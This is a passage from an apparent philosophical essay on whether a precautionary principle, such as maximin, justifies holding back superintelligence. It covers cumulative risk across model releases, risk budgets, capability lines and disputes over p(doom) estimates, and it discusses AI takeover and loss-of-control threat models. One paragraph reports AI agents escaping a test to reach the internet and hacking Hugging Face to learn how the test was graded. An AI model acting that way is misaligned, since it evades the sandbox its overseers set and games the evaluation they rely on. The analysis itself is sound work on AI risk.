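In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), the philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that no single decision rule or formula can capture precaution. She denies that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about precaution, even in his central cases. She describes several precautionary practices in navigational systems that together do better, and that nobody can rank by strength.

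A captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and stay well clear of the rocks, and none of these involves comparing worst outcomes in a table. Much of what people call precaution in AI is similar, such as testing systems in stages, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down. If Thalos is right, maximin might still be the correct rule for choosing between proceeding and holding back, but caution would require more than following it.

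Steel instead objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nobody needs a philosophical principle to justify a precaution that is certain to prevent a disaster and requires almost no sacrifice, and real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. Other decision rules also agree with maximin in such cases, so Gardiner's core case cannot show which rule to follow when the conditions no longer hold. In the table for superintelligence, if today's world is worth 99 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, then maximin, minimax regret and expected utility all favour holding back. The rules begin to disagree as today's world becomes less valuable.

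Steel is right about the limits of the core, but "trivial" seems the wrong word for AI. If someone established that all four conditions hold for superintelligence, it would follow that companies should stop what several of them are now doing. The agreement between rules would then be an advantage, since people could act without first settling a dispute in decision theory. Establishing the conditions is difficult, and the principle doesn't help with that.

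### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Sunstein has persistently criticized strong precautionary principles, but *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends one for catastrophes. It gives three reasons to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

One reason for a precautionary principle is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of eight million, but it is unlikely to feel as bad. A second, political reason is that officials have a motive to delay a precaution without justification if its costs fall now and its benefits come in the distant future. Someone who maximizes expected utility can accept both reasons, because both are about correcting mistakes.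 Only the remaining reason, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, could justify a rule like maximin.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, pairs this with a principle for irreversible harm. Regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of such a harm should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, which he calls an "option". Holding back on superintelligence preserves an option of this kind if people can still build it in ten years, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Maximin and expected utility may differ on how much to give up for the option.

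Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He then describes four conditions under which it is attractive:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may be worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
- The probability distribution has a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
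- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Any one of these can be enough, whereas Gardiner requires all of his conditions to hold. But when the worst outcome is not improbable, or is improbable but bad enough, conventional cost-benefit analysis can justify the precaution and maximin adds nothing. For example, if today's world is valued at 99.99, both rules favour holding back even when the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand.

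Maximin may be useful under fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein becomes more hesitant in those cases. Sunstein says the choice is difficult when eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. He is also wary of regulating a technology that offers a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", which he treats as the mirror image of a worst case. Advanced AI may offer both, so superintelligence remains a hard case on his account. Gardiner's principle does not apply if people care a great deal about the miracle, unless they adopt something like Aldred's reading.

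### The charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle cannot be a rational decision rule in any form. He tried to find a version so modest that every supporter would have to accept it, and then to show that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of his main result:

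- *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the chooser should prefer the safer option, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *The Archimedean condition.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but non-fatal one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
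- *Dominance.* If one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world, the chooser does not prefer the other.
- *Total order.* The chooser can rank all the options, without going round in circles.

Peterson proved that these premises contradict each other. He thought the last three were reasonable, so he rejected the first, but he allowed that precaution might still guide what people believe or how they go about deciding.

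Boyer-Kassem's example of the Archimedean condition shows how it conflicts with the precaution premise. A gamble has four possible results, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a 25% chance. Lowering the chance of +10 to 15% and raising the chance of +5 to 35% makes the gamble worse. Lowering the chance of −10 to 15% and raising the chance of −5 to 35% compensates for this. The average result is still zero, so a person who cares only about the average is indifferent between the original gamble and the new one. But suppose that −10 is fatal. The new gamble lowers the chance of death from 25% to 15%, and if that difference is large enough to count, the precaution premise requires a preference for the new gamble, which contradicts the indifference.

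Boyer-Kassem has three replies. He argues that the theorem applies only if people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when they cannot. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not know that they might damage the ozone layer. He also rejects the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself describes a fatal outcome as one that even enormous benefits do not justify risking, so a supporter of precaution has already denied that such exact compensation is possible. His third, more general reply is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale.

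Finally, Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson misdescribes the principle, because his formal version compares only the most likely fatal state for each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. To add some numbers, suppose that repair Y kills the team in one state of the world, which has a 12% chance, and repair X kills them in eight states, each with a chance of about 6%. X is fatal about 48% of the time, so any cautious person would choose Y. Under Peterson's version, X is preferable because 6% is less than 12%.

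Stewart (2025) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that repairing these faults does not remove the conflict. He drops dominance and total order. His chooser need not be able to rank every pair of options or judge which of two events is more likely, but must find at least one option acceptable in any set. He also weakens the Archimedean condition so that it requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, where one is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe but is still acceptable. His precaution premise is that such an option is never acceptable, which directly contradicts the weakened condition.

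Suppose a careful programme to build superintelligence has a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a good future and an 85% chance of leaving today's world as it is. A faster programme has a 10% chance of extinction, an 85% chance of the good future and a 5% chance of changing nothing. If extinction has a utility of 0, today's world 60 and the good future 100, the expected utility is 61 for the careful programme and 88 for the faster one. If doubling the chance of extinction counts as "sufficiently more likely", anyone who considers the faster programme even permissible must reject Stewart's precaution premise.

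The nuclear example does not undermine this version, because Stewart considers only options with one catastrophic outcome each and counts every state that leads to it. Steel objected to Peterson's condition that there is no non-arbitrary way to find a change that *exactly* compensates for a greater chance of catastrophe. That objection does not apply here either, because Stewart's proof does not involve exact compensation. The point about unknown outcomes still partly applies. Stewart allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without a list.

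Stewart also strengthens a simpler result of Peterson's, about a principle that treats two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose one plan has a 9% chance of a permanent loss of control that people survive and a 1% chance of extinction, and another plan reverses those figures. Both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the principle treats them as equally acceptable. But if extinction is worse, the first plan is clearly better. Supporters of precaution can avoid this result fairly easily by accepting that some catastrophes are worse than others.

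Given the main result, defenders of the precautionary principle face a harder choice. They must either refuse all trades of the kind Stewart describes or give up his precaution premise, and both options are logically consistent. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify doubling a real chance of extinction can deny that Stewart's acceptable pair exists. That denial becomes harder to defend as the chances shrink. If the two programmes carried risks of one and two in a million, and the faster, riskier one would cure most diseases, refusing it would look much stranger, unless risks that small count as negligible.

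Neither theorem applies to maximin, because maximin violates the precaution premise. The careful and faster programmes have the same worst outcome, so a follower of maximin has no preference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction. Peterson was therefore wrong to think that every supporter of precaution must accept the premise. But few people could accept being indifferent between those two risks. The natural fix is to break ties by choosing the option less likely to end in the worst outcome, and anyone who does so accepts the premise again, along with the refusal to trade.

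Gardiner's principle is less open to objection, because it applies only when knowledge of likelihoods is missing or very unreliable and further gains matter little. Stewart instead suggests weighing benefits against risks first, then using caution to choose among the remaining options. Lara Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), would base precaution on giving extra weight to worse outcomes, even when their probabilities are known.

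For the choice between proceeding and holding back, Gardiner's formulation has the advantage of giving a definite instruction and stating the conditions under which it applies. Someone who thinks the benefits of superintelligence are too valuable to postpone can say which condition fails. The other formulations either leave more to judgement or, like Peterson's, compare only options that all carry some risk of catastrophe.

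| Formulation | What triggers it | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | No postponing of cost-effective measures merely for lack of full certainty |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | A threat of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, an open process, and proof from the activity's proponent |
| European Commission (2000) | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review |
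| Gardiner (2006) | Rawls's three conditions and a credible threat | The option that maximin selects |
| Sunstein, catastrophic harm (2006) | A possible catastrophe | Precautions against the worst case |
| Peterson's modest version (2006) | One option sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad catastrophe, with neither risk negligible | A preference for the safer option |

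## Deciding what counts as one choice: a single release or the whole course of development

Anyone who applies Gardiner's principle to AI first has to decide how much an option includes. "Proceed" could mean releasing one model slightly more capable than the last, or releasing better and better models until one is a superintelligence. The verdict may depend on which one people mean, because the principle covers only realistic threats. Few people think the next modest upgrade to a chatbot could realistically end in extinction, so for that choice the extinction column drops out of the table and a follower of maximin has no catastrophe to avoid. The column stays in if the choice is the whole course of development, since many more people think that could realistically end in extinction.

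The size of the choice also affects Rawls's second condition, but in the opposite direction. People who forgo one upgrade lose fairly little, so they may not care much about the gain, but forgoing the whole course of development might mean losing cures for most major diseases. The sacrifice therefore looks small and the threat far-fetched until the choice is widened, which makes both look serious.

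### Small risks that add up

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes this problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), drawing on Johanna Thoma's article "Time for Caution". In Vredenburgh's rough version of the precautionary principle, a decision-maker should not choose a policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. For many new technologies, a set of decisions reaches that likelihood even though no single decision does. Thoma calls these cumulative risk cases.

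Suppose a government takes precautions whenever the chance of extinction exceeds 1%, and companies plan 20 releases that each add a 0.1% risk. No release triggers precautions on its own, but together they carry a risk of almost 2%, about twice the threshold.

Vredenburgh thinks the principle will probably require the government to allow the releases if it judges them one at a time, because each offers significant benefits at very little risk. (Strictly, nothing has triggered the principle, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies, with the same result.) If the government judges all 20 together, the principle favours restraint, so no decision is right on both views.

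Vredenburgh concludes that the outcome will depend on how far ahead decision-makers happen to look. Given their record on climate change, she doubts that they will look far enough to ban powerful AI. She was replying to *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. She agrees, partly because of the problem of scope.

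The conflict can arise even if the releases do not make each other more dangerous. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved this for a principle that sets a threshold for catastrophic risk and allows some trade-offs below it. Such a principle can permit every item in a set but forbid the whole set. In his example, a planner who judges each agricultural chemical when a farmer applies to use it may end up allowing a combination that her principle forbids. To avoid this, she would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone might ever want to use, which is impossible.

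Regulators already use thresholds of this kind. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, cites American agencies that regulate cancer-causing substances using cut-offs such as an added individual risk of one in a million. Someone exposed to a thousand substances at that limit would face an added risk of about one in a thousand.

Expected utility largely avoids the problem because it has no threshold. Someone who maximizes expected utility weighs the added risk of each release against its benefits, however small the risk, so 20 small risks count about as much separately as together.

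### Vague thresholds and past risks

The obvious reply to Vredenburgh, that the government should keep a running total of the risk and stop at 1%, faces the problem that the threshold is vague. Nobody believes that a risk of 0.99% is acceptable and a risk of 1.01% is not. The real threshold is more like "about 1%", and no particular release takes the total across it. A developer can therefore plausibly say, year after year, that one more slightly better model will make no difference.

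Thoma identifies another way to exceed a limit on risk, which is to ignore past risks. After ten safe releases, a company that looks only ahead will act as if it has used none of its risk allowance. Ignoring past risks is not obviously a mistake, since a danger that people have survived can no longer hurt them, but resetting the allowance for each release leaves the total risk unlimited. Thoma therefore argues that a precautionary principle has to constrain a series of decisions over time, which the usual formulations do not explain how to do.

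A sharp threshold also causes problems. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* discusses a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over ordinary benefits. If a catastrophe begins at a precise number of patients in intensive care, one extra patient can outweigh any economic gain. If the number is vague, the rule can lead to cyclical choices or leave people with no permissible option. Stefánsson grants that extinction may be different, because it either happens or it doesn't. But the *probability* of extinction comes in degrees, so a limit on that probability must be vague or somewhat arbitrary.

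### Decisive and accumulative risk

The probability of catastrophe can build up from one release to the next. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the harm can build up too. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

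Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilization alone, but together they leave it fragile. (Not every such collapse would be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here.)

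Accumulative risk is the clearest case of Vredenburgh's problem, because an accurate safety test of one model could still miss the danger. She compares it to banking before a financial crisis. Deregulation let banks hold less and less cash, but for decades a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing went wrong badly enough to prompt stricter rules. The whole system was vulnerable by the time the weakness was visible.

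Decisive risk can also accumulate, since each decision to build a slightly more advanced system may add a little to the chance of a sudden takeover. For this kind of risk, it may be enough to treat the series of increasingly capable models as the unit of choice, but for accumulative risk the unit has to include how people use AI across the economy, politics and the military, even if the models stop improving.

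### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a single decision. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the taxi driver's decision to the one Sam Altman faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint: nobody had a reliable probability of catastrophe for GPT-5, the stakes were vastly larger on both sides, and the driver at least asked the passengers. The second is the most debatable, because providing a useful product to many millions of people is a much better reason to take a risk than saving five minutes. The larger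 stakes support his conclusion only if the possible loss grows by much more than the benefit, as he believes it does.

Häggström does not demand zero risk. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a fatality risk of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. He thinks crossing a street even has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. So some level of risk above 10⁻³⁰ must be acceptable. One in a million may already be too high, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, but Häggström doubts that such a calculation can settle the matter alone.

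He borrows his term for the acceptable level from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. It plays much the same role as a break-even probability. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, so he separated the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well, but he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

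Aaronson would accept a 2% risk once, in exchange for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. A new model might be very useful, but it will not provide all those answers, so accepting a 2% risk for each release would be a much worse trade. Häggström warns against this. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

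### The arithmetic of repeated releases

If each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving the first release, about a 96% chance (0.98 × 0.98) of surviving the first two, and a 0.98ⁿ chance of surviving the first *n*. The chance of survival falls below one half at the 35th release, to 49.3%. If five companies each released three models a year, the 35th release would come in the third year.

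| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 | Survival falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% | the 35th release |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% | the 69th release |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | the 693rd release |

A record of releases without catastrophe is only weak evidence that releases are safe. Even if each release had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten in a row would pass without one about four times out of five.

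The sum treats releases as independent, though it only needs each release to carry a 2% risk given that all the earlier ones went safely. Even that may be false. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the usual way of training models is fundamentally unsafe, and that if it is, each release has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The first release then has a 2% risk. If it goes safely, that is some evidence that the method is sound, and the risk of the second release falls to about 1%. The total risk never exceeds 4%, however many releases follow.

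This is less reassuring if each model is more capable than the last, because a weak system's good behaviour may be little evidence of how a strong one will behave. Suppose the first release has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points with each release. The probability of surviving every release so far falls below one half at the 37th, although none of the first 20 has a risk above 2%.

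A company that treats 2% as an allowance can also cancel out the benefit of experience. If a run of safe releases lowers the risk of a familiar kind of model to 1%, the company may decide that its allowance permits a more ambitious one. As long as every release carries the full 2% risk, the figures in the first row of the table still hold.

### Policies, budgets and lines

A company that will release any model with an estimated risk below 2% is already following a policy, and it could judge that policy instead of each release. This partly answers Vredenburgh's claim that nothing in the precautionary principle determines whether to assess a single release or the whole series. People care whether humanity survives all the releases, so a company that expects to make many more leaves out something important if it considers only the next one.

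Judging a policy requires foresight about models that nobody has designed yet, the same difficulty Stefánsson raises about the chemicals. The company's future leaders will also have to keep to the policy even when one exception looks harmless. A company controls only its own releases. A government can adopt a policy for every company in its territory, but covering the whole course of development would take an agreement among all the countries able to build superintelligence.

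A cumulative risk budget expresses such a policy as a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a company's risk tolerance as a budget to allocate among the capabilities it develops. A company could allocate more to coding, for example, if it accepts a greater danger of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models. Under either scheme, a company could still start a new budget with each release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) addresses a similar problem with software quality, where a series of small, tolerated losses in performance can leave a model far worse than the original. It suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a cumulative budget for the losses.

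If humanity limits the total risk of catastrophe to 2% and expects 35 equally risky releases, each release can carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700. AI companies would have to share the 2% limit, because ten companies with separate 2% limits could together create a risk of about 18%. They would also have to measure risk in the same way, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent criteria for acceptable risk across developers as an open problem. Once they had reached the limit, they would have to stop releasing models, however promising the next one was.

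Somebody also has to choose the 2%. Häggström points out that if everyone had a veto, as patients do over their own treatment, hardly any large engineering project could go ahead. He instead wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He would also require developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

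Budgets have a more basic flaw for a follower of maximin. Telling whether a release has used up one in 1,700 or one in 170 requires fairly reliable probabilities, and Rawls's first condition for using maximin holds only when such probabilities are missing. A society that could run a budget would therefore have much less reason to use maximin.

Fixing a capability line in advance avoids most of this. For example, people could agree not to build any system able to take over AI research from humans until some condition is met. The line replaces a long series of small decisions with one large decision about whether to cross it, which is close to the choice between proceeding and holding back. It also deals with vagueness as a speed limit does. Driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than at 50, but a somewhat arbitrary limit is better than having every driver decide what counts as too fast.

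A line will sometimes forbid a safe system or permit a dangerous one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises setting thresholds very conservatively, with a margin of safety, while keeping them flexible enough to change with better evidence. That flexibility could bring back the original problem if companies ask to move the line a little each time they approach it. The line should probably apply to building a system as well as releasing it because, as Häggström observes, a company's own staff have to use a model to test it.

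Every developer able to reach the line would have to accept it, or governments would have to impose it, as with the capability limits that some AI laboratories have proposed. Even then, the line would do little about accumulative risk, because systems well below it could still weaken the institutions that people depend on. For that risk, Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock, though researchers have not yet developed good ways to test a whole society.

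## Testing the first condition: are there reliable probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Researchers have published many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, and quote them so often that they have a nickname, "p(doom)". Rawls's first condition depends on whether any of these estimates is reliable enough for a government to tell if the danger is above or below the break-even probability.

### What people estimate

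Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He does not claim this figure is precise. He uses it to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course.

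Other estimates range from well under 1% to almost 100%. Most of the individual figures below come from two articles by the news site Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The research group AI Impacts ran the survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

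| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" from AI | 99.99% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" from AI | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction from AI | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% |
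| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Some prominent researchers avoid giving a number. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hinton gives a number, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

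The tournament was more careful. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

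A related study compared a group concerned about AI, which estimated a 25% chance of extinction by 2100, with a group of skeptics, which estimated 0.1%. According to *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), the concerned group noted that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence, so more evidence may not quickly resolve their disagreement.

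Estimates also depend on who is asked. A February 2026 survey covered people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks and were due to attend a summit. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. A high figure is to be expected from this group, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have an obvious reason to go into AI safety.

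These figures, like Hinton's earlier ones, are not quite the *p* in the table for superintelligence. Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence in that time. If he thought there was a 50% chance that someone would build it by then, and that AI could not kill everyone without it, his 10% would correspond to a *p* of 20%. Part of the disagreement would probably disappear if everyone answered the same question, but it is hard to believe that the whole 250-fold gap would.

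### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him in a post on X. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also thought current risks were low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

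Franzen (2026) soon objected in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected to the number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume it is an expert estimate, but that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

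The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) presented two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, as answering Hubinger in its headline material, but acknowledged that they had not addressed the 10% figure directly. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) was mainly a response to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest in control, which means limiting what agents can do even if their goals are wrong. They reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather deal with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, one by one.

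Their case against figures like Hubinger's is in the 2024 essay.

### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, a theory, or a good forecasting record. They argued that none of these works for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these reveals much about whether people could control a superintelligence. The deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that these deaths are too few to show a trend,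 and that any trend would describe today's technology.

A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects small AI failures with an AI catastrophe.

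Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two separate things to go wrong, and a forecaster thinks the chance of each is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. The combined risk is then 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% or 0.01%, with equal probability. The average is about 21%, although three times out of four the risk is below 1%. Someone who maximizes expected utility still has to use the average, which depends heavily on the forecaster's guess that 90% is as likely as 1%. If the forecaster gives 90% only a one-in-four chance for each, the average drops to about 5%.

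The remaining possible basis for trusting a probability of AI catastrophe is the forecaster's track record. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001, hardly worse than one who gave the right figure. If an everyday event does happen, a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.07 better than one who said 60%, a difference 700 times as large. Someone who is slightly better at everyday forecasts can therefore have the better record while overstating the probability of rare dangers by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who are perfect except that one never goes below 1%. It would take around a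 trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which was better.

This argument is strongest against small probabilities. If a forecaster's 50% predictions almost never came true, we would soon notice, so a track record could in principle help us judge someone who gives figures like Irving's. But the record would have to cover events relevantly similar to AI catastrophe, and nobody has one that does.

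Averaging many forecasts doesn't guarantee a reliable probability, because the forecasters may share the same biases. The right way to combine forecasts also depends on what the forecasters mean by them. Lohn considers two independent experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If each means "I have this much evidence for it, and otherwise I don't know", their combined confidence in catastrophe is 32%. If each means that the remaining 85% or 80% is confidence that catastrophe won't happen, the standard calculation gives about 4%. A survey that asks only for a probability doesn't show which meaning an expert intended.

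Narayanan and Kapoor also argued politically that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number without a method behind it does not meet that standard. They thought forecasters were more likely to exaggerate the danger than to underestimate it, but they set underestimation aside mainly because they thought the burden of proof was on people who want restrictions. Someone who thinks developers should have to justify exposing everyone else to the risk will not accept that placement of the burden.

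Their recent writing still places the burden of justification on those who propose restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated ones, especially if society could instead become better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. In their September 2026 essay, they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, which they can justify without a probability of extinction because AI agents have already carried out such attacks.

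### Refusing to give a number

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid acting on an estimate. Suppose a minister decides that no estimate can be trusted and lets companies build superintelligence. If catastrophe is worth 0, today's world 99, and success 100, building it has the higher expected utility only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The minister has made the choice that an estimate below 1% would justify, without having to defend that estimate.

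This applies to the 2024 essay too. Narayanan and Kapoor told governments not to restrict AI development and said that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an event without a reference class. They recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A policy could easily meet the second requirement and still be much too weak if the risk were 12%.

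The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons about the danger without settling on an estimate of it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular view. He nevertheless agreed to advise a new institute that recruits mathematicians to AI safety. He reasons that if their work lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the probability starts at 50% or 1%, but the argument still depends on the 0.1% figure, which is no easier to justify than Irving's 50%.

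Sunstein accepts that an observer can infer probabilities from people's choices, but he denies that this makes the probabilities reliable. One could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars, strangers and strange noises, though this would not show that the dogs know the odds. In another example, which he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be talked into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it.

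The reply is right that a government has to take a side, but having to choose is not evidence for either side. Savage's followers will still say that a rational minister must have some probability in mind, but even a definite hunch may fall well short of the factual basis that Rawls required.

Most critics of p(doom) oppose strict limits on AI, yet if they are right that the numbers are worthless, they have established the first condition for using maximin. Rawls gave a similar reason for distrusting probabilities, namely that people must justify fundamental decisions to others. Unreliable probabilities alone do not support either Rawls's conclusion that people in such a situation should judge options by their worst outcomes or Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that governments should leave developers free.

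### What forecasts of capabilities can show

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable. People can check who has predicted AI progress well. The 2022 tournament included questions about AI progress, and on those that have since resolved, both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, both groups were asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI companies announced such results in July 2025, sooner than either group had expected.

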